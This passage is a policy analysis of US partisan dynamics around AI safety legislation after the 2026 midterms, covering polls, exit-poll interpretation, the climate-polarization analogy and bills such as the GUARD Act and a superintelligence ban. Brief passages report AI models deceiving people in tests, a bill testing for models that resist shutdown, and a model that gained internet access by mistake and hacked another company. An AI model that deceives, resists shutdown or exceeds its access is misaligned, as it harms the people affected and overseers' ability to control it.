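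Neither exercise measures the fear of losing control of AI separately from other concerns. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on LessWrong, comes closer. Its author had one AI model search for statements by every member of Congress and another score them. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members. Among the rest, taking artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) seriously did not follow party. The post lists 21 members who do, ten of them Republicans. But by its labels, only four of those ten showed even qualified concern about safety, compared with ten of the eleven on the Democratic side. Most of the other six Republicans worried about losing a race with China. AI scoring is noisy and the author only spot-checked the results, but they suggest that Republicans who expect very powerful AI tend to draw a different conclusion from it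 than Democrats do.

All three exercises cover the outgoing Congress. Many of the Republicans in them lost their seats in November, so advocates should rebuild the lists in January before deciding which offices to visit.

### Which party voters trust

Voters who agree about a rule may still disagree about who should enforce it. Anderson and Bishop reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, based on a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults. A third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats seem to have distrusted the people then running the government, two months into Trump's term, rather than regulation itself. Republicans would probably feel the same under a Democratic president.

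In June 2026, Verasight asked who should have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree about safety, and 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government. The question did not mention how well the government would do the job. Only 9% of respondents thought that AI companies proposed regulation out of a genuine wish to protect the public, so it is risky for advocates to rely on a lab's endorsement.

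For most of 2026 neither party seems to have had a clear advantage with voters on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation 24% answered "about the same", a minority but the largest share for any of the eight. A commenter on Seth Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* cited a poll in which 22% of voters agreed with the Democrats on AI, 23% agreed with the Republicans, and 51% saw no difference or didn't care. That last group was only about 20% on immigration, crime, the environment and abortion.

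The election may have changed this. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on AI data centers in a Hart Research poll for the campaign group Climate Power. Climate Power had campaigned on the subject and wanted that result. The question was also about data centers, which raise electricity bills, so the advantage may not carry over to rules on dangerous models.

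### How much voters care

Polls on the salience of AI, meaning how much it matters to voters compared with other issues, are discouraging for advocates. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a national survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Some 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not put AI in their top two.

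Coxon's resignation quickly raised AI's salience. Shor wrote that it had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. AI then ranked 22nd of the 39 issues he tracks, about level with crime. An NBC News poll in October found that 3% of voters called AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

Herd and his commenter disagreed about what such figures mean. The commenter argued that AI would not decide a meaningful number of primary votes, since politicians meet countless groups that each think their cause is the most important. Herd replied that voters' concerns are so scattered that AI could matter even if few people prioritised it. He pointed out that immigration was the top issue for only 7% in the poll they were discussing, yet candidates certainly talk about it. He also expected opinion to move suddenly,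 as it did before the Covid lockdowns. Opinion did move quickly in September 2026, but the October figure supports the commenter on the size of the effect.

### What the exit poll can and cannot show

After the midterms, the numbers appeared to rise sharply. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Voters in these two groups backed Democrats over Republicans by 65% to 33%, but that does not establish that AI helped Democrats win the election.

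The arithmetic doesn't support that. Suppose, for illustration, that Democrats won the national House vote by 54 to 44, with 2% going to others. Then 100 typical voters would divide like this:

| | Voted Democratic | Voted Republican | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called AI and data centers crucial or major | 36 | 19 | 1 | 56 |
| Did not | 18 | 25 | 1 | 44 |
| All voters | 54 | 44 | 2 | 100 |

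Democrats win easily among people who cared about the issue and lose among those who didn't. But the table would look exactly the same if AI had changed nobody's vote, as long as two-thirds of people already voting Democratic and 43% of people already voting Republican called the issue major. Democratic voters had a reason to call it major, because they were voting against Trump, the best-known defender of data centers.

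Now suppose instead that two of the 36 Democrats in the top row would have voted Republican if the issue had never come up. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so without the issue Democrats would have won 52 to 46, and AI would account for four points of their ten-point margin. The table would still look the same. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after the campaign or compare otherwise similar races.

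Other evidence from the election is mixed. Most Republicans opposed having a data center built near them but mostly voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason reported that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its writer thought this might be because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so Democrats couldn't distinguish themselves much on the issue. Candidates in harder races may also have been quicker to try the message.

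Voters could call several issues crucial at once. CBS News (2026) reported that majorities of women, Latinos and young people called the cost of living crucial. A data center's effect on electricity bills is part of the cost of living. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centers, but respondents ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of rogue AI would have given the same answer in the exit poll, and voters angry about their bills were probably far more common.

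The NBC and CBS figures shouldn't count as two confirmations, either, because a single firm, SSRS, interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). The margin of error was only 0.6 points, but that precision doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the question.

### Whether a party cue changes minds

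The gap between Republican voters and lawmakers could close if lawmakers move toward their voters or if voters follow Trump. Low salience makes the second more plausible, because people who have thought little about an issue have the most reason to adopt the views of politicians they trust.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a party leader's endorsement changes support for AI safety rules. The closest is a small test in Verasight's June survey. Verasight described a plan to make AI companies give half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told some respondents, chosen at random, that Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Support was 69% overall and 59% among Republicans when Sanders wasn't named, and 64% overall and 48% among Republicans when he was.

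The 11-point drop fits the theory of party cues, but the evidence is weak. If a third of the sample was Republican, about 280 Republicans saw each version, and chance alone could produce a difference of up to ten points. Sanders is also one of the best-known figures on the left, and the plan would put half of a private industry into public ownership. A request for outside audits with Ted Cruz's name on it might get a quite different response. Almost half of Republicans still supported the plan with Sanders's name on it.

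In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report a much larger experiment that leaves out the parties. In late 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly showing them an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI, automation and the economy, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one cut it by 2.6. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign a petition.

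More surprisingly, they found that political talk brought people closer together. Those who began hopeful about the technology responded more to the gloomy statement, and those who began gloomy responded more to the hopeful one. This is good news for advocates who want to persuade across party lines, but the statements came from fictitious politicians with no party and concerned jobs rather than catastrophe. Voters may be less open to a speaker they know belongs to the other side. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, described a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* that found beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow political divisions in North America, and that warned politicians could exploit them.

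Another randomised study, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was registered to run from August to November 2026. It prompts people to think about their own identities before they divide $100 among four organisations, so it too will not measure the effect of an endorsement.

A donor could fill this gap in the evidence fairly easily by funding a survey that describes the same audit bill in three ways: with no sponsor, with Trump's opposition, and with a well-known Republican's support. Suppose 85% of Republicans support the bill when no sponsor is named, and the donor wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 75%. Each version would need about 250 Republicans, or about 450 if the sample needs as much weighting as the AI Policy Institute's did. At 450 each, the three versions would need about 1,350 Republicans, four times as many as the institute interviewed. The same test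 would also be worth running on Democrats with Trump in favour, since a Republican president's endorsement might reduce support on the left.

### Indicators to track

The best early warning of a growing party divide would come from asking Republicans identical questions at intervals. Changes in wording can create or hide a gap of ten points, so a single new poll is weak evidence of a shift. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares answers to the same questions from February–March and June–July 2026, broken down by party, with about 1,300 adults in each wave. Both waves came before Trump's posts, so a third would let advocates compare opinion before and after them. They should watch whether Republican support falls, which would suggest that the posts are influencing voters, or whether Democratic support merely rises. Either change would widen the gap, but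 only a fall in Republican support would make it harder to find the votes for a law.

The share of voters who see no difference between the parties on AI deserves as much attention as support for any policy. If that share drops toward the 20% typical of immigration or abortion, voters will have come to see the parties as divided on AI, even if people in both parties still support an off switch. Advocates should also check which voters are coming to care more about AI. If it becomes a higher priority only for Democrats, Republican candidates will have little reason to discuss it, while Democratic candidates will compete to sound tougher.

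The simplest way to tell whether lawmakers are dividing by party on AI safety is to see whether new safety bills have lead sponsors from both parties and whether rank-and-file members then join them. It would also be worth repeating Newsweek's category scores with the new Congress. If the parties' average scores on safety move apart, as their averages on data centers already have, the party divide will have spread to safety itself.

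Legislators may change how they argue about AI before they change how they vote. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, draws on a survey of state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that AI bills drew support from both parties while the problem was still loosely defined and legislators deferred to academics and other neutral experts. Cooperation narrowed once AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, lobbying grew more organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to binding ones. Only 129 legislators answered the survey, about 2% of those invited, and the case studies covered only bills that had passed, so the evidence is weighted toward successes.

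Advocates can still use their list to spot warning signs at a hearing. A party split is more likely when members discuss an audit bill as a climate, civil rights or big-government question, when each party calls its own witnesses, or when a bill moves from disclosure to penalties. In September, Trump tried to link AI safety to climate change. If Republican committee members start making that comparison unprompted, they are following his lead.

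## Working with both parties

The first argument for a bipartisan strategy is the vote count. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will need at least four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill and eleven to override a veto. Supporters also argue that laws backed by both parties are harder to repeal, and that when one party becomes identified with a cause, the other opposes it by reflex. The evidence on votes is strong, but there is little evidence that bipartisan laws are harder to repeal. Advocates support the claim about reflexive opposition mostly with the example of climate change, a comparison Trump also drew in September 2026.

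### How often a party gets its way alone

Political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee listed 254 policies that majority parties in Congress had named as priorities between 1985 and 2016, then checked what became law. On about half of them, the majority got nothing. Only ten, or 4%, were clear successes over the other party's opposition, according to a University of Maryland summary of their work.

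Nine of those ten came while one party held the presidency and both chambers. The tenth was a change to budget rules that did not need the president's signature. So in three decades, no majority got most of what it wanted on a priority the other party opposed when the opposing party's president had to sign the bill. Democrats would be attempting this if they tried to regulate AI without Republican support in 2027 and 2028.

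The figures don't prove that recruiting a Republican sponsor makes a bill more likely to pass, because members of the minority may join bills they already expect to succeed. The figures also stop in 2016. Since then, each party has passed large tax and spending laws alone through reconciliation, but a requirement for outside audits would probably not qualify. Curry and Lee later found that disagreement within the majority party was a bigger obstacle to its priorities than the filibuster, so a few Republican votes would also protect a bill against Democratic defectors.

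### Whether bipartisan laws last longer

The public opinion researchers Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula applied the claim about repeal to climate policy in *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticises the environmental movement. Some activists had given up on persuading Republicans and wanted to beat them at the polls. Merkley and Stecula replied that Democrats were unlikely to keep the full control of government they had won in 2020, and that lasting climate policy would need Republican support.

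Later events partly bore them out. Democrats passed large climate subsidies without Republican votes in 2022, and Republicans cut many of them in 2025. But Democrats also passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, without Republican votes, and it survived a Republican repeal attempt in 2017. Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that parties generally struggle to roll back as much as they can pass, unless an issue has become extraordinarily political.

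Congress passed the climate subsidies through reconciliation, so a simple majority could also remove them. Repealing an audit law would take 60 Senate votes as long as the filibuster survives, whichever party wrote the law. Republican backing would probably matter more for how a later administration treated the law than for preventing repeal. A hostile president can leave an office unstaffed or read its powers narrowly, and senators from the president's own party are in the best position to object.

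### What happened to climate change

Before the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, Republican and Democratic voters held similar beliefs about climate change. In 2000, Gallup found a 14-point gap between the parties in the share of people who worried a great deal about climate change. By 2017 the gap was 49 points. It had grown by an average of two points a year, too slowly to make one poll look very different from the last.

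Many activists blame fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks for spreading doubt about climate change. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested a different explanation, that prominent Democrats had driven Republican voters away. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and used software to track signals from politicians in the news. Scepticism moved with signals from party leaders, especially Democrats. They then ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more doubt about it.

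News coverage had given Republican voters plenty of such signals. At times Democrats appeared in more than half of all climate stories, and nearly all of those Democrats wanted action. Republican politicians eventually appeared in fewer than a tenth, and during George W. Bush's presidency under 20% of their messages questioned the science. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, featured in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out. Around that time, 75% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably.

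This doesn't settle how much of the partisan divide over climate change Democrats caused. Politicians probably talk about climate change most when they are pushing for costly laws, so Republican voters may have been reacting to the laws. George Marshall, replying in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, attributed attitudes to built-in biases, experience and group identity, and thought people would find it especially hard to unite against a dispersed and costly threat. But *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives doubted global warming largely because of what political leaders said, while what leaders said had nothing to do with their views on evolution. AI is new and complicated, as climate change was in the 1990s, so opinions about it are probably just as easy to change.

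Experiments may also exaggerate the effect, because they often show people a bare statement of who supports what. *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte, 2025) instead used 70 real news articles, which included policy detail and vaguer signals. Most people's views barely changed, according to Poliscidata's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. A single hearing with too many Democrats on camera probably does little harm, but ten years of such coverage could still do a lot.

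On AI, unlike on climate change, the clearest partisan signal came from a Republican president, so some Republican opposition would have appeared however carefully advocates had chosen their allies. Advocates can still influence who speaks for safety, although that will be harder from January, when Democratic committee chairs will decide which hearings to hold. Republicans who change position can narrow a partisan gap as well as widen it, and opinion can move faster than it did on climate. Merkley and Stecula point out that many Republican leaders at first dismissed Covid, then reversed course, and their voters followed, before the parties' messages diverged again.

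### Sponsors from both parties

Advocates usually start by finding a lead sponsor in each party, so that other members can ask a colleague from their own party about the bill. The best-known pair on AI is Hawley and Blumenthal. Their most popular bill, the GUARD Act, is about protecting children rather than preventing catastrophe. It would bar under-18s from companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or therapy. It had 12 co-sponsors by April 2026, eight Democrats and four Republicans, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

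Their Senate bill on severe risks, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, attracted no co-sponsor except Blumenthal, according to Reason. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials would look for signs that a system deceives its operators, resists being shut down or pursues goals its designers never intended. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Anyone who released a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1m a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

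The bill requires developers to take part before releasing a model but sets no pass mark, so a developer could submit a model, receive an alarming report and release it anyway. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, which could include licensing. Under the bill's text, officials would only draw up options, with nationalisation as one possibility. Reason magazine went further, writing that the department could nationalise a technology it thought too dangerous.

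The bill's breadth shows how its sponsors accommodated each other. Its list of "adverse" incidents covers loss of control and use by terrorists, but also the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labor markets. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal described the bill as a check on threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. The Energy Department would have trouble testing a model's effect on the labor market. But the extra items don't weaken the duties that matter to safety advocates, and even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) finds only a handful of small problems with the bill.

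The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Jay Obernolte, a Republican, as the member introducing it, while Lori Trahan, his Democratic partner, published it on her website. If Merkley and Stecula are right about how voters react to the other side's politicians, having a Republican lead is a sensible way to win over Republicans. Trahan will be in the majority when she brings back her stronger version, and it is unclear whether Obernolte will still sponsor it.

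Former officials from opposing administrations have also worked together. On 4 May 2026 Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's, published a joint article in the New York Times. Its opening, posted on the Foundation for American Innovation's website as *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), calls AI an immediate risk to national security. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and compulsory safety audits of frontier models. Chip controls polled better with Republicans than with Democrats in June 2026, so Ball could offer them to his own side in return for audits. Agreement was easier because neither man was in Congress or faced a primary.

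### Arguments and messengers

Shortly after the 2024 election, staff at AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), described their lobbying of Republicans in *Making a conservative case for alignment*. They had met members of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers. They began with explanations rather than proposals, saying that nobody fully understands what happens inside a model and that models improve predictably as they grow. Then they gave examples of weak security at the labs and Chinese theft of American technology. Once they understood this, lawmakers started suggesting measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute.

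The AE Studio staff presented alignment as a conservative project, since its purpose is to preserve what people have built. They also argued that an AI system outside American control would threaten the country's sovereignty as much as a Chinese system would. They asked for a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project and said a conservative approach didn't require slowing AI down or restricting open models.

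The AE Studio staff's account is encouraging, but it is self-reported and gives no count of meetings or changed votes. The staff acknowledged that AE Studio does the kind of research it wanted the government to fund. They also thought Trump was likely to be sympathetic to the basic concern, a guess that looks poor after his "hoax" posts. Their most useful finding is probably that more than 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers they had surveyed did not call themselves conservative. They warned against sending people who only pretended to be conservative, and thought the movement needed more real conservatives.

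The Alliance for Secure AI is a nonprofit that wants a cautious approach to the technology. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, its chief executive, the campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, traces much of the right's unease about AI to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede humans. Peyton Hornberger, who runs its communications, divides people's worries into harms happening now and threats to humanity's existence. Concern about harm to children has drawn in people with no history in AI safety. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, fought the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 because it would have undone protections for children that Texas had just passed. She still wanted Texas to regulate AI lightly.

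These allies may not want audits of frontier models. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for caution but also said they wanted the AI revolution to speed up responsibly. Ball told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people who fear catastrophe fit in better on the right than on the left, because progressive critics can't accept that big technology companies are about to build something important. He may be right about activists and intellectuals, but the Republicans in Congress who take very powerful AI seriously seem to worry more about China than about losing control of it.

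Leicht thinks better vocabulary alone will fail. In 2025 he mocked the idea that the movement could call itself "AI security" and bring Republicans the same demands. Congressional aides can look up who supported California's failed 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, and will ask what has changed. He thinks advocates have to give up some of their positions to win support in both parties. AE Studio did this by leaving out any call for a slowdown, and Ball and Buchanan did it by pairing chip controls with audits.

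### Quiet lawmaking and open campaigning

Some advocates want to keep AI safety out of the news. They hope to pass legislation through what insiders call "Secret Congress", where many bills pass with votes from both parties because few voters are watching and neither side would gain from a fight. Merkley and Stecula's advice on science policy supports this approach. They describe a trade-off in which more attention to an issue makes the parties more likely to take opposite sides on it.

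Leicht objects that this works only for measures that impose little burden. If a bill burdens somebody heavily, one party has a reason to publicize it and campaign against it. A confidential channel for labs to report near misses, or more money for the government's testing centre, could probably pass quietly in the yearly defence bill, but a power to stop a company from releasing its flagship product could not. After September 2026, even modest bills are likely to attract notice if they have "AI safety" in the title.

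Publicity doesn't always divide the parties, though. Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long use of chatbots attended the committee meeting on the GUARD Act, and every senator on the committee voted for the bill. Curry and Lee found that, on average, about two-thirds of the minority party in the House voted for landmark laws, which are well publicized. Publicity is dangerous when it leads party leaders to take opposite sides, as Johnson, Schumer and Trump did within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

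Quiet work also gives party leaders little reason to find time for a vote. When the GUARD Act left committee, the Senate had not scheduled a vote on it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Hawley and Blumenthal using the alarm of mid-September to press congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, the separate Senate talks on catastrophic risk were stalling. A bill that is already written and has sponsors from both parties can benefit from such a brief period of attention. Advocates can do the drafting quietly and save the campaign for when a vote is possible.

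### What a broad coalition costs

Critics say that a bill broad enough for both parties will be too vague to matter. The GUARD Act gives them some support, though bargaining narrowed that bill without making it vague. To get it through committee, its sponsors limited age checks to companion chatbots, softened a criminal ban on sexual conversations with minors, and dropped a rule that chatbots remind users every half hour that they aren't human. But they kept the central ban and raised the criminal fine to $250,000 per offence.

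Advocates who work with both parties have to decide how far to narrow a bill to win support. Suppose they rate a strict law, with audits and a power to halt releases, at 10 points of safety and give it a 5% chance of passing in the new Congress. They rate a weaker version with Republican sponsors at 3 points and give it a 25% chance. The expected value is 0.5 points for the strict bill (5% of 10) and 0.75 for the weaker one (25% of 3). With these odds, the weaker bill is the better bet as long as it keeps more than a fifth of the strict one's value.

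Passing a weak law may also persuade Congress that it has dealt with the subject. If advocates count that as a loss of 1 point, the weaker law is worth only 2 points, and its expected value falls to 0.5, the same as the strict bill's. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the chances to within a few percentage points, but the example shows that the two camps disagree about whether a weak law would lead to a stronger one. Advocates who think audits are the first step towards licensing will take the weaker bill, while those who expect Congress to act only once should hold out.

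Compromise can weaken a federal bill and also undo existing state protections. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing in September would override state AI laws. If the final version is weak, advocates could lose the legal duties they have already won in California.

### The president's hold on Republicans

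Another objection is that sponsors don't matter if Republicans follow Trump. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley called for new rules and promoted a coming bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it* (Belmore, 2026) reported that, at about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. Since the Senate passed a Democrat's other bills that day, the AI bill's subject seems to have been the problem.

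Supporters of the strategy reply that they don't need most Republicans. They can also point to 2025, when Senate Republicans joined the 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former Trump press secretary, had sent congressional leaders a letter opposing the ban on state laws, which 16 other governors signed. Republicans can oppose a policy more comfortably when they don't have to oppose the president, and the letter praised Trump's vision of American dominance in AI before rejecting that one provision.

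Working with Republicans was easier before Trump personally called the danger a hoax. A Republican senator who backs audits now contradicts his repeated claim. Four senators might do so, particularly those who aren't facing a primary soon, and Public First Action's Republican super PAC exists partly to help candidates who take that risk. A veto override is hard to imagine while Republican voters still approve of Trump. A bipartisan bill therefore probably has to be one he would sign or let become law, which limits its contents more than Hawley's or Cruz's views do.

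### Lost time

Winning over Republicans takes time, and people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years think they have none to spare. Almost no senator publicly opposed the aim of the GUARD Act, yet it took about six months to get from introduction to a committee vote. Opponents can also deliberately prolong negotiations by asking for one change after another until an election arrives.

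Working only with Democrats wouldn't produce a federal law any sooner, however, because they can't pass one alone before 2029. Bargaining does harm when Democrats put off things they could do alone, such as holding hearings or passing laws in states they control, to avoid upsetting a Republican partner. Advocates can limit that harm by setting a deadline. If the lead Republican hasn't agreed to a text by, say, the end of June 2027, Democrats can go ahead with subpoenas and state bills while remaining open to a deal.

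### Signs of failure

The simplest warning that a bill lacks bipartisan support is that all its sponsors come from one party. In March 2026 Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to cancel Trump's executive order against state AI laws. He had five Senate co-sponsors, and five members introduced a companion bill in the House. All of them were Democrats, according to the list in Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). Less than a year earlier, 99 senators had voted to protect the same state laws. Schatz's bill probably drew no Republican sponsors because it attacked an order Trump had signed.

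| Senate bill | Subject | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Children and companion chatbots | 5 | 8 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Use of copyrighted work in training | 1 | 2 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Testing frontier models for severe risks | 1 | 1 |
| GUARDRAILS Act | Cancelling Trump's order on state laws | 0 | 6 |

*Lead sponsors included. The first three counts date from April 2026, the last from March.*

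Hawley wrote the first three bills. If he is the only Republican on each new testing bill, the partnership lets Blumenthal call the bills bipartisan but doesn't bring the other three votes. Republicans who join him in the first few months matter most if they sit on the committee that will handle the bill. A bill that gains only Democratic supporters after its launch is becoming a Democratic bill, even if a Republican introduced it.

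Other signs can suggest that Republican support for a bill is weak. If each round of talks removes a requirement from the bill and no new Republican signs on, advocates are making concessions without gaining support. If Republicans keep praising the bill but won't ask their leaders for floor time, they may want credit for concern without having to vote. And if the conservative groups that advocates work with talk only about children and chatbots when they visit Congress, the coalition has formed around a different subject from the advocates' own.

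## Working mainly through one party

Advocates who doubt that four Republican senators will ever support AI safety legislation can focus on one party. Most people who recommend this mean the Democrats, and they tend to make three claims: that one party's majority is the quickest way to a law, that AI safety is a fight against corporate power and belongs with the populist left, and that partisan groups don't polarize an issue that is already popular. These claims don't depend on each other. A donor who believed only that partisan groups do no harm would fund activists on both sides, and a donor who only wanted a quick law might not care about corporate power.

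### What a majority can do alone

Effective altruists were debating whether to work mainly through one party before ChatGPT existed. Some of them pointed out that plenty of major policy has come from partisan efforts, and that a political faction brings not only votes but also officials who will take small administrative steps, and donors and campaigners who keep working when the party loses power. They thought a bipartisan idea was more agreeable but more likely to be ignored. The GUARD Act, which passed committee unopposed and is still waiting for a floor vote, supports their view so far.

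Democrats have many proposals for AI policy in 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote the day after the midterms that the party's first priority had to be a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like the Food and Drug Administration's. AP listed milder proposals, including federal safety standards and mandatory incident reporting, but found no clear consensus on which would make it into a final bill. Lawmakers hadn't decided whether to create a Senate committee for AI.

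Even if Democrats agreed on a bill, the filibuster and the veto would keep it from becoming federal law. But from January they can investigate on their own. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked about how many subpoenas his party would send to the tech industry, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Subpoenas could uncover test results that the labs have not published, and former employees could testify under oath at hearings. The findings might improve a later law, but an investigation doesn't oblige a company to do anything about a dangerous model.

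The claim that working through one party is faster is much stronger in the states, where a party that holds the governorship and the legislature can usually pass a bill by simple majority within one session. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced his own plan days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

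The earliest realistic date for a strict federal law is 2029. Suppose a donor gives Democrats a 45% chance of holding the presidency and both chambers that January, a 40% chance of then getting past the filibuster, and a 50% chance of spending that effort on AI. The chance of all three is 9%. If a strict law is again worth 10 points of safety, waiting for it has an expected value of 0.9 points, compared with 0.75 for trying to pass the weaker bipartisan law by the end of 2028.

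Waiting looks slightly better until the donor considers that a law in 2029 is useless if the damage comes first. Once that seems more than about one chance in six, the weaker and earlier law is the better bet. This is awkward for the strategy, because the people who want the strictest laws tend to be the ones who expect dangerous AI soonest. (The numbers are invented, and a donor can of course pay for work on both.)

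### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the left's most ambitious AI bill on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and published it on 23 September. Reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had convinced Casar of the danger, according to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Sanders's office cited that summer's accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and one at Meta, where a testing mistake gave a model internet access and it hacked another company. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives the details.

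The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to send the department their plans before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one. The other main bills in Congress stop short of full licensing like this. The government could force a company that broke the ban or the pause to dissolve, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

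The definitions in Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence would cause trouble. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a much lower standard than beating them at everything, and a prosecutor could argue that some products already on sale meet it.

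The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Researchers have already found frontier models deceiving people in tests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want to outlaw today's chatbots. The sponsors would need narrower wording to avoid banning them.

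Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who courts conservatives, said its sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". A strict bill on the left may have helped his outreach by giving him room to look moderate, but it may also have hurt it by forcing him to keep his distance. No one seems to have measured which effect is larger.

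The *Los Angeles Times* article reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress, and the odds are still long in a Democratic one. Trump has since written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Sanders, who wrote the left's strictest bill, still hopes to persuade the Republican president. He told NPR that Trump is a good politician who "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

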